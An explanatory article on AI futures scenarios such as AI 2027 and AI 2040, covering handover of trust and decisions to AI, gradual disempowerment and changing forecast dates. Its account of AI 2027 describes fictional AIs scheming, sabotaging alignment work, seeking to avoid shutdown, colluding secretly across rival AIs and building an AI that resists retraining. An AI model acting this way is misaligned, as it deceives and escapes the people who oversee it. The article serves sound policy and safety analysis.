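# Long-run AI scenarios: handing control to AI systems or halting development

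## What is a long-run AI scenario, and what is it for?

A long-run AI scenario is a concrete, dated story of how artificial intelligence (AI) could develop over years or decades, and of how governments, companies and the public respond. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) runs from mid-2025 to about 2030 and includes the arrival of machines far more capable than any human. Its successor, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and ends in 2040, when the humans in the story give AI systems a large share of control over the world. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, produced both. People write such stories to test whether each event could plausibly follow from the one before it, given what everyone involved wants and knows.

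### Four terms

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote both scenarios, defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo told the legal-affairs outlet Lawfare in August 2026 that such a system would also be faster and cheaper than people, and that nobody had built one yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for any single system that can do a wide range of tasks, and people disagree about whether present models already qualify.

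An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability once AI systems do the research that improves AI. The systems write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, which speeds up research and produces more capable systems that do the next round even faster. AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies, though Kokotajlo noted that they had not yet automated the whole research process. Nobody knows how fast progress would be if they did. In *AI 2027*, getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

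Compute is the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI. Engineers measure training compute in arithmetic operations. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵, and Agent-1, a fictional system in *AI 2027*, took 4 × 10²⁷, two hundred times as many. Research experiments need compute too, so a government that limits chips also slows research. In *Plan A*, a list of open questions, *AI 2040*'s lead author Larsen (2026) gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

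Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, intended. Developers now shape their models partly through human feedback, which works as long as humans can tell good work from bad. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says the hard part is keeping an AI system's goals in line with its developer's even when humans can no longer give it accurate feedback. Kokotajlo also told Rodriguez and Cox (2026), of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a very capable system might realise it had the wrong goals and hide this until it no longer had a reason to. Its developers would then see good test results until the system failed.

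### How a story differs from a forecast

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind both scenarios, also publishes ordinary probability forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has reached that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The forecast concerns a single quantity, and a median leaves half the probability on later dates. A scenario has to commit to one outcome for each event in its story, such as whether the United States nationalises its AI companies.

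Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to be entirely right. A story with ten independent turns, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of getting them all right. Lifland accepts this, and told AXRP that the aim was to be as plausible as possible at the chosen level of detail. He gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would develop the particular goals they have in *AI 2027*.

The writers also can't just pick the most likely event at every point. Lifland gives the example of a shock with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The most likely outcome each month is no shock, so a writer who always chose it would describe three years without one. Yet the chance of at least one such shock over three years is about two in three. A realistic story therefore needs some unlikely events, even though critics can object that each one is unlikely. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably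 had too few such events.

Readers still tend to take the date in a title as the forecast. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because AI could take decades longer than expected but could not arrive much sooner than a date only two years away.

### Sets of contrasting futures

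Planners more often write several scenarios at once without choosing among them. An early set for advanced AI appears in physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes twelve possible aftermaths. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a line or two. In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI openly runs society and most people think this is good. The "Protector God" intervenes so discreetly that many humans doubt it exists. In "1984", a human surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research, and in "Reversion", society gives up modern technology in the style of the Amish. The scenarios describe end states, without dates or the steps leading to them. Tegmark wanted readers to ask which future they would like, but he said in IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0* that friends who heard the question usually listed things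 to avoid. The twelve scenarios include both AI rule and a halt to AI progress, but humans stop short of superintelligence through a police state or a pre-technological life, never through a negotiated halt among modern states.

Governments want scenarios about the nearer future. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five possible futures. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. For the first edition, in 2023, the office picked five factors that were both important and uncertain, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts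 voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition has six factors and treats labour displacement as a separate one.

The office assigns no likelihoods to its five scenarios. It also leaves British government policy out of them so that a department can test its own policy in each.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion, each with two endings. The Centre's researchers started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, and whether twenty or more countries and regions, including China, the EU and the US, sign a binding limit on AI development. The answers can be combined in 512 ways, and the researchers discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they dropped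 every future with a US–China arms race but no automated AI research, because they thought governments would not race so hard for a slower technology. This is a political judgement, and someone who thinks prestige alone can drive an arms race would have kept those futures.

A set of scenarios covers more possible futures than a single long story, but in less depth. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners who work from one scenario are more likely to anchor, meaning they let their first estimate fix all the later ones. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this risk and would like to see many competing scenarios. It goes into depth because some problems only become apparent when a writer has to work out how one month leads to the next.

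### Prediction and recommendation

A scenario told as a single long story can be predictive, describing what its authors expect to happen, or prescriptive, describing what they recommend and what they expect to follow from it.

*AI 2027* is a predictive scenario, with the stated aim of being accurate rather than recommending anything. The team wrote one period, then the next, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They also drew on comments from over a hundred people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which each participant pursues the goals of an assigned actor. The published version forks near the end, into a branch where the leading company keeps racing and a branch where it slows down. According to Lifland, the team tried for a while to write a good ending for the second branch that would hold up even if alignment took more than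 two or three months of extra work, but they could not make the geopolitics believable.

*AI 2040* describes itself as primarily a recommendation, and it gets those extra years by assuming that the American government adopts its plan. Other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The scenario presents the effects of adopting the plan as predictions. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that anything like the plan will happen at 5–20%. Even without the deal, AI would progress more slowly in the scenario than Kokotajlo expects. Superintelligence would arrive in 2030, whereas his median for the full automation of AI research, an earlier step, is the end of 2028.

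This mixture has drawn complaints. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a round-up by the blogger Zvi, lists the objection that the scenario conflates realistic prediction with aspiration, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likened parts of it to a fairy tale. "Governments won't do it" is a weak objection to a recommendation, since people often recommend unlikely things, and a 5–20% chance is worth working for if the stakes are as high as the authors believe.

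A narrower version of the complaint is more serious. The prediction assumes that governments adopt the plan and then keep choosing well. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America in the story "makes only good choices". Besides signing a deal, American voters and politicians have to handle mass unemployment and enormous new wealth sensibly for a decade, and the scenario relies on trustworthy AI advisers to explain why they would.

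### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) makes the case for using scenarios to test policies. It argues that many AI policies fail once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If an actor in the story passes up an obvious advantage for no stated reason, the policy depends on an unstated optimistic assumption.

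An imaginary law requires any AI company that catches a new model deceiving its testers in the company's own tests to stop work on that model for ninety days. In March a company catches one and stops. A foreign rival two months behind draws level in May and leads by June. Other companies see this and now have a reason to test less, or to test early, before a model is capable of deceiving anyone. So the lawmaker revises the law to give the testing to outside inspectors.

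When the author runs the story again, the inspectors catch a model deceiving people and the company stops, but on day ninety its researchers still don't know why the model did it. The law lets them resume work anyway. The author therefore replaces the deadline with a standard, so that work resumes only once the inspectors are satisfied. Nobody can say how long that will take, and the foreign rival still has no such duty. The author must either accept that the company will lose its lead or add an agreement with the rival's government and a way to check that it complies.

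The AI Futures Project ran into the last of these problems in its draft. The writers had the United States and China agree to a pause, then realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed their real-world policy priorities to match.

Passing the test proves little. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should ask for a blueprint, but shouldn't award the contract just because the builder provided one. Psychologists have found that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, so someone who has spent a year on a scenario will tend to overestimate how likely it is.

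Failing the test is harder to interpret than the group's slogan suggests, because the result depends on the background story. Strict legal liability for AI companies looks useless in the world of *AI 2027*, where a company unsure of its most advanced system has a Chinese competitor two months behind. In a world where the main danger is criminals misusing AI, the courts survive long enough for liability to have an effect. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, and says that scrutiny at least brings the disagreement about background into the open. A reader commented on the essay that leaders often act on ego or whim, so a story in which every state follows its incentives will mislead. The essay allows for such behaviour if the writer gives an explicit reason for it, but it is hard to predict when a leader will act on a whim. The claim that many proposals fail is so far supported only by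 a handful of short examples that the group itself calls oversimplified.

### The forecasters and the two courses

The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. Kokotajlo, its executive director, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and in 2021 wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier forecast in story form. Thomas Larsen, who led the work on *AI 2040*, previously founded an AI safety advocacy organisation. Lifland specialises in forecasting AI capabilities, and Romeo Dean specialises in chips. Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt joined them in writing *AI 2040*. Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it readable and did less on *AI 2040*, which does not list him as an author. The group has an audience in government, and Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Its members also take positions in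 the debate they write about. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on humans under current conditions, which is relevant when judging the group's scenarios.

People who share that fear and want governments to stop the race to superintelligence mainly favor one of two courses. The first is Plan A, which *AI 2040* recommends. Under this plan, the United States and China make a deal, AI progress continues slowly and jointly, and in a 2040 handover, humans give control to AI systems they have come to trust. Superintelligence arrives after the handover, later that year. The second course is a global halt, an international agreement to stop building more capable AI for decades or until someone has shown that it is safe. The AI Futures Project calls its version Plan S. Larsen describes it as a halt meant to last at least a few years, with variants that differ over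 what would allow work to resume, such as progress in alignment or in enhancing human intelligence.

Plan A is worked out in more detail than Plan S, the halt. Larsen wrote in July 2026 that nobody had publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much depth as Plan A, and he put Plan S first among the scenarios he wanted someone to write. Critics of Plan A can therefore point to the month in which it might go wrong, while the halt's weak points mostly haven't been written down yet. The detail also gives Plan A an advantage it may not deserve, because a future described year by year is easier to believe in.

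## What counts as handing control to AI?

An AI system could be strong enough to seize power while humans still make every important decision. It could also make the important decisions under such close guard that any attempt to seize power would fail. Daniel Kokotajlo separated these two conditions in March 2026 in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft he posted for comment before the AI Futures Project settled the vocabulary of its next scenario. ("Handoff" is a common variant of "handover".)

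In a trust handover, people put AIs in a position where they could seize control, and rely on them not to. In a decision handover, people let AIs make the important decisions, in name or in practice. This includes cases where a human must still approve everything but always approves what the AI recommends.

Kokotajlo gives a small and a large example of each. In the small example of a trust handover, a programmer lets Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, write most of a program. Tests suggest that the model could hide a security hole the programmer would never find, but that it probably wouldn't, so the programmer carries on. The programmer hands over decisions too when they stop choosing the file structure or the interface design, type in a general goal, and accept every suggestion that doesn't look absurd within two seconds.

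The large examples come from *AI 2027*. In September 2027 of that story, many thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 do the leading company's research, help run its network security and advise its executives, and the company has just asked them to design their own successor. They appear loyal. If they aren't, the company can't stop them, and quite possibly nobody can. The example of a decision handover is set in July 2028, in the story's other ending. America's superintelligence, Safer-4, formally obeys a committee of humans. It negotiates and implements a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee doesn't object. Whenever members had objected before, Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, and they ended up agreeing.

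People who argue about handover often mean different amounts of control. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who complains that critics confuse AI "running the world" with AI driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software. Kokotajlo uses "trust handover" and "decision handover", without qualifiers, only for large-scale cases. Trust handover has happened once some set of AIs could plausibly take over the world, and decision handover has happened once AIs are in practice steering society.

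The committee in the treaty example could have said no, and Safer-4 might well have obeyed. Kokotajlo still counts this as a decision handover, comparing it to a child king who lets a Grand Vizier run the kingdom. The king's word is law, but anyone predicting whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's.

### Why one can happen without the other

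An AI might be honest and obedient enough that nobody need fear a takeover, and yet have long-term goals that make it a bad choice to run things. The board of a fast-growing nonprofit can face a similar problem when choosing a chief executive. Some candidates might lie to the board, force out their rivals on it, and one day prove impossible to fire. Another would do none of this and would follow every instruction, but has a different philosophy and a greater appetite for risk. The board can trust this candidate and still be right not to hire them, because the organisation would drift in a direction the board never wanted.

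| | Humans make the important decisions | AIs make the important decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs could not seize control** | The world in March 2026, when Kokotajlo thought AIs were still too weak to take over | AIs run society, but other AIs and human monitors guard them so well that a takeover would fail |
| **AIs could seize control** | *AI 2027* in late 2027: Agent-4 could take over, while executives and politicians still argue and give orders | *AI 2027* in July 2028: Safer-4 negotiates a treaty and the committee nods it through |

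Kokotajlo finds the top-right case hard to imagine on a large scale, but it is ordinary on a small one. For example, an online shop can let an AI set all its prices within limits the AI cannot change. For whole societies, he expects decision handover to come after trust handover, possibly long after.

Each kind is a matter of degree. With trust, it matters which AIs people rely on. At one extreme, a single copy of one model runs a company's security and could replace the whole network with copies of itself. At the other, many different models from different companies inspect one another, and humans lose only if all of them collude. It also matters how easily the AIs would win, from very easily to just barely. With decisions, it matters how much latitude the AIs have. A combat drone may have no human in the loop at all, while other AIs may need approval from people who think hard, hold firm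 views and veto whatever looks bad to them. If those people are opinionated enough, they are making the decision themselves rather than handing it over. A later essay, *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, adds the question of who hands over control, which could be one AI company, a government, a coalition of governments or humanity as a whole.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect most leaders of AI programmes to trust AIs too early and hand them decisions too late. They think companies and politicians may well let AIs automate AI research, or build them into the military, while the evidence is still consistent with the AIs scheming. The same leaders would then keep a human in the loop long after that person did little except slow things down. Kokotajlo calls the period in between the "worst of both worlds". The AIs control their own data centres and improve themselves, so humanity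 already risks a takeover, but they have no authority over problems that they could solve much better and faster than people can.

The group isn't confident about this, and the nonprofit board shows why. If the AIs are trustworthy but have different long-run goals from people, people should be glad they kept control of the decisions. The delay is a waste only if the AIs are fit to decide, and leaders might not know whether the AIs are.

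### Objections to the distinction

One reader found the distinction practically meaningless until the forecast about timing. Kokotajlo called this a good point and offered another use for the distinction. Having a separate term for trust makes it harder for people who plan to let AIs automate research as soon as possible to deny that they are planning a handover. They can currently deny it by saying that the AIs will stay in the data centre and humans will make the important decisions.

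A commenter called Onni objected that unless Kokotajlo says where trust handover begins, nobody can show that a forecast of it for a given year was wrong. The draft is also inconsistent. It mentions, as one ideal, never handing over trust because AIs keep watch on one another, then describes nearly the same arrangement as a mild form of trust handover. Onni feared that people would exploit the vagueness. They could predict a very risky handover and, if challenged, claim only that the AIs in an automated economy could surely take over if they all acted together, which is almost impossible to refute. Kokotajlo answered that he didn't think the concepts were unfalsifiable, but agreed it would be nice if they were easier to measure.

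One test is whether a takeover would succeed if every AI joined in. If it would, humans have handed over trust, however many AIs are watching one another. Nobody can run this test, but it separates the two arrangements in principle, and there is some indirect evidence. Another commenter pointed to Anthropic's published assessment that Claude Opus 4.6, an early-2026 model, probably could not carry out significant subtle sabotage without often being obvious about it. Zvi also reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants the government to get reports on how far companies have automated the relevant work. A trend in either sabotage ability or automation could show that a handover was getting close, though neither would give a date for it.

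Onni also asked whether shareholders have already handed over trust to employees. A company's staff could destroy it if they all decided to, and boards spend relatively little time watching them. The working class could expropriate the shareholding class if it acted together. Hardly anyone would call this a trust handover, since employees have such strong incentives not to do either. Onni suggested dropping the word "trust" and asking how much oversight there is, how well designed the checks and balances are, and whether power is concentrated in one AI or spread over many competing ones. Kokotajlo liked the analogy, said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own proposal, and asked for alternatives.

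The analogy is limited because employees have separate interests and families, and it is very hard to organise thousands of them in secret. Thousands of copies of Agent-4 might all have the same goal, and they pass work to one another all day. This difference is a reason to prefer Onni's measures, because the risk depends on how many independent parties would have to join a plot.

Another commenter described a president who makes every decision personally but bases them all on briefings from Agent-4, and thought this looked a lot like decision handover in disguise. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American policy research institute, describes something similar called "agenda control", in which an AI has no vote but shapes the options that humans see. People don't notice that options are missing, because they never knew about them.

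Under the vizier test, the president's decisions have passed to the AI if an outsider could predict them from the AI's views alone, no matter who signs the orders. The president still holds control if they regularly get analysis from elsewhere and act against the AI's briefing. The test works less well when the president and the AI agree, because a president who blindly follows good advice behaves the same as one who would have reached the same view alone.

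A co-author of Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* also disputed Kokotajlo's rule of thumb that people should hand over trust only to trustworthy AIs. The co-author replied that doing so could make sense even with a serious chance that the AIs were scheming, if the alternatives were worse. Kokotajlo had allowed for that case in the draft, but urged his critic not to treat a step as reasonable merely because people will probably take it. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AIs that might be misaligned, divides the subject much as Kokotajlo does. In what it calls full deference, humans use and trust the AI for everything, and could not contain it if it were badly misaligned. The co-author thought that getting AIs that are wise about questions whose answers are hard to check, such as an AI company's safety strategy, and that are really trying to answer them well,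 might be a bigger obstacle to a good decision handover than AIs seeking power.

### Handover that nobody decides on

Onni doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that clearly felt like handing over trust. Control might instead pass to AIs through many small choices. Boudreaux points out that each decision to delegate something to an AI may make perfect sense, and that there could be millions of them.

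*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how control could pass to AI without any AI plotting to take power. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures broadly serve human interests, though nothing guarantees that they will. People keep them serving those interests partly through explicit choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly implicitly, by being needed. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers, and a culture that stopped its members from feeding themselves would die out with them. This implicit control is easy to overlook because no society has yet existed without it.

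Then AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Companies that keep humans in jobs AI does better lose business to competitors that use AI, so even owners who would rather employ people face pressure to replace them. Workers lose their wages, and with them much of their influence as consumers.

A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, whose government lives on income from oil or other resources and so depends less on its people's consent. Politicians also come to rely on AIs for advice on which laws to pass and how to word them. In culture, AIs produce more and more of what people read and watch, and an idea no longer has to keep its followers alive and productive to spread. Where the economy already rewards something bad for people, such as addictive media, AIs pursue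 the reward more effectively than humans did.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Citizens might try to use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they succeed, they have more to spend next time. At first the loss of power is relative, and people's share of influence falls even though they may be growing richer. Eventually it could become absolute, leaving humans "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and perhaps unable to secure the basic means of survival.

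The early stages of handing over control might be hard to notice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that humans will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AIs working alone. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work is out of step with what people working without AI would value, economically and culturally important work would drift away from human values even while every team still included a person. The study distinguishes this from simple deference, which need not be a loss of power.

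*The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay based on a Harvard lecture, illustrates the economic step with a single company. Dean Ball, who wrote it, works at OpenAI but presents the essay as his own view. The company's AIs do its research, negotiate its contracts, allocate its capital and manufacture its products, all better than rival companies do, even those whose human staff use AI. If a human manager now only slows the business down, the owners have a powerful incentive to let the AIs run it. A contract that waits until Thursday for a manager's signature may go to a competitor whose AI signed on Monday. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, humans lose control of commerce, and markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

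Ball leaves open what happens next. Machines that valued humans highly might make everyone rich, or a small number of people might end up with all the power, or nobody would have much. He opposes the unspoken expectation that human primacy will end, which he calls the "silent consensus".

According to MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, the entrepreneurship teacher Paul Cheek argues in a new book that companies lose competitive ground by keeping humans in the loop on decisions that AI can make more efficiently. His advice isn't evidence of how many companies will follow it or whether those that do will become more competitive.

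*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between domination, in which AIs actively exercise power over people, and disenfranchisement, in which AIs play the key role in determining humanity's future. Ball's company requires only disenfranchisement, so no one in Ball's economy has to be conquered.

### Would every human lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the serious objection that people who lose their wages don't necessarily lose their property. Humans own the companies and the chips by default, so if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that at more than half. Owners wouldn't fall behind by being slow, either, because they could let AIs invest for them without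 supervision. Whoever has the money would also still decide which cultural products sell.

The critic thinks the mechanism takes power from most people and concentrates it in a few, but doesn't see how it would then disempower the American and Chinese presidents or the heads of the AI companies. If alignment is solved, truthful AI advisers can warn these people of what is coming. They can also cooperate more easily because there are few of them and they deal with one another repeatedly. The critic guesses that a world where alignment is solved and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

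The same critic tried to build the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than expected. The scenario has about twenty leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries, and AIs that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Using these AIs pays well, so people adopt beliefs that excuse it and come to prefer AIs that play down the long-term risks. Careful investors hold on to their wealth for a while but become a shrinking minority. The scenario requires the AIs to stay slightly misaligned for years, even while millions of AIs work on alignment, and the critic doubts that this would last.

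One proposed safeguard is to give everyone a personal AI that represents their interests. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, by a co-author of the original paper, argues that companies and states would have representatives too, and could pay for far stronger ones. Today a person can sometimes outwit a large corporation because the corporation also has to think with human brains. In the future the person's cheap model would face the corporation's most expensive one, and the corporation's many AIs would coordinate better than millions of personal AIs with different aims. Another co-author, David Duvenaud, told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that ordinary competition would cause a race to the bottom even if everyone's AI were perfectly aligned with them. The inequality between representatives is a good reason to think that ordinary citizens would lose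 influence, but it does little to show that the owners of the strongest AIs would lose theirs, which is what the critic disputes.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a sociological objection. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, every feedback loop makes the decline worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening and organise for or against it, so the course of events could branch, reverse or turn into open conflict. Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance might fail because the companies' growing wealth buys political influence. If Jedlička is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but we still don't know who would win the conflict.

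Even if the owners keep their wealth, they may no longer decide anything. The critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects humans to do almost none of the work or decision-making, and thinks this would be good if the AIs were aligned. That is a decision handover by Kokotajlo's definition, so the critic disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whose interests the AIs' decisions would serve. The owners would keep the legal right to overrule their AIs, but they could use it only if someone still knew how to run the company. A commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* warns that institutions can remain intact on paper after losing the competence to take back control.

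## How does control pass to AI in AI 2027, and how has that forecast held up?

In *AI 2027*, control passes to AI in about a year, mostly inside a single company. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real company, and give it a Chinese rival called DeepCent. OpenBrain wants AIs that speed up its research because it is racing both DeepCent and its American competitors. Each new system takes over work that OpenBrain's staff used to do, and eventually work that they used to check.

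### How Agent-4 gets into position

AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up research with a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks of ordinary progress on algorithms that OpenBrain makes in one week with AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. By March 2027, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of an AI system called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. The multiplier still only reaches 4, because research also needs experiments, and someone has to judge which ones are worth running. By June it is 10, and most of the human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful.

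Checking the AIs gets harder at the same time. Agent-3 can reason in long lists of numbers instead of English, so researchers can no longer read its reasoning and have to ask it for a summary. People need several days to check one day of its work. OpenBrain's managers are wary of its strategic advice at first, but they come to rely on it as its short-term suggestions succeed.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 by September 2027. Each is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly fifty times as fast. Agent-4 is also a superhuman hacker, and OpenBrain, which fears Chinese spies, has it handle the company's cybersecurity. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks but could check honesty only in a few narrow areas, so it ended up with the goals of continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown, and it cares almost nothing for what humans want.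 If it keeps looking loyal, OpenBrain will let it design the next model, Agent-5, which it intends to make loyal to Agent-4. It therefore has no reason to break out of the data centre.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-4 defend its network and design its next model because Agent-4 is the best at both. Together these two jobs amount to a trust handover, although nobody at OpenBrain decides that Agent-4 should be able to take over.

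The company notices signs that Agent-4 may be misaligned. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes that monitor Agent-4's internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. But the probes also raise false alarms, and each sign could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

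In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government puts its own officials on an Oversight Committee alongside the company's executives. The story's ending depends on the committee's decision. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on and builds Agent-5, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and humans eventually lose control, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 51*. The AIs kill everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a *Guardian* report.

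### The committee in the slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to message one another in English. Researchers then question isolated copies about their past work, and the copies contradict each other, which is enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but this limits its multiplier to 20, whereas Agent-4's had reached 70. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but researchers can see how, and by January 2028 they have used it to develop an aligned successor.

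On paper, humans are in charge. The committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The whole committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AIs' goals and rules. Every member can read the others' conversations with the AIs, so nobody can use an AI to plot in secret.

In February 2028 the President asks Safer-3 what to do about China, and it offers three options: hold back and lose the lead, race for dominance, or make a deal. The President chooses to race, so a human still decides, but from a list the AI wrote. In April OpenBrain builds Safer-4, a superintelligence. AIs wrote most of the evidence that it is safe, and some alignment researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. At a summit in June, the two AIs steer the talks, Safer-4 through some American delegates' earpieces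 and DeepCent-2 through the Chinese delegates' laptops.

DeepCent-2 is misaligned, and it secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts. In July, the two AIs produce a real treaty and a decoy for the public, and they agree to design a third AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the real one. Both countries will replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, which will uphold the treaty despite any later order or attempt to retrain it. Safer-4 reports all of this truthfully to the White House, and the American side readily agrees.

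The committee could have vetoed the plan up to that point. Once most of the world's AI chips run Consensus-1, a committee vote can no longer undo the treaty. The committee began handing over decisions by habitually agreeing with Safer-4, and for the treaty, at least, that handover is now permanent.

Humans keep some decisions. In September 2028 the committee ensures that both sides in the presidential election get roughly equal help from the AIs. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee later gives up its power or uses the AIs to end democracy. Safer-4's obedience makes it safe from the committee's point of view, but would also make such a coup possible. So even the more hopeful ending leaves an AI making nearly all the important decisions, and about a dozen people able to use it to seize power permanently.

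### What the authors claimed, and how the dates moved

Kokotajlo and colleagues presented AI 2027 as their best guess at one of many possible futures. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", the milestone that Agent-3 reaches in March 2027, was 2030. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. According to an early critique, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, with one possible exception, nobody associated with the project seemed to expect things to go as fast as they do in the story.

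AI 2027 says its forecast is least certain after 2026. Through the end of that year, it mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up its own development, and the paper says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower. It does not endorse the slowdown ending as a plan, and it calls that ending's assumptions about alignment optimistic.

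The group's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In July 2025 the group corrected its timelines model, which moved the model's median a year and a half later. By January 2026 newspapers were reporting that the group expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and some treated this as a retreat from 2027. Kokotajlo answered that the group's forecasts had been later than 2027 from the start and were now a little later still. The group then published Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, to correct the misunderstanding. In February Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The April update moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028.

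The latest revision, on 16 August 2026, made the forecasts slightly earlier again. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also introduced a simple way to estimate the date of the Automated Coder milestone from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Uplift is 1 when AI gives no help, so they track uplift minus 1, which they assume grows exponentially.

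Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which would put it in late 2027. The forecast also depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody can yet measure well. Kokotajlo's lower bound for it is 1.04, the bottom of the range in a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Starting from there, with the five-month doubling time, the milestone would arrive in spring 2030.

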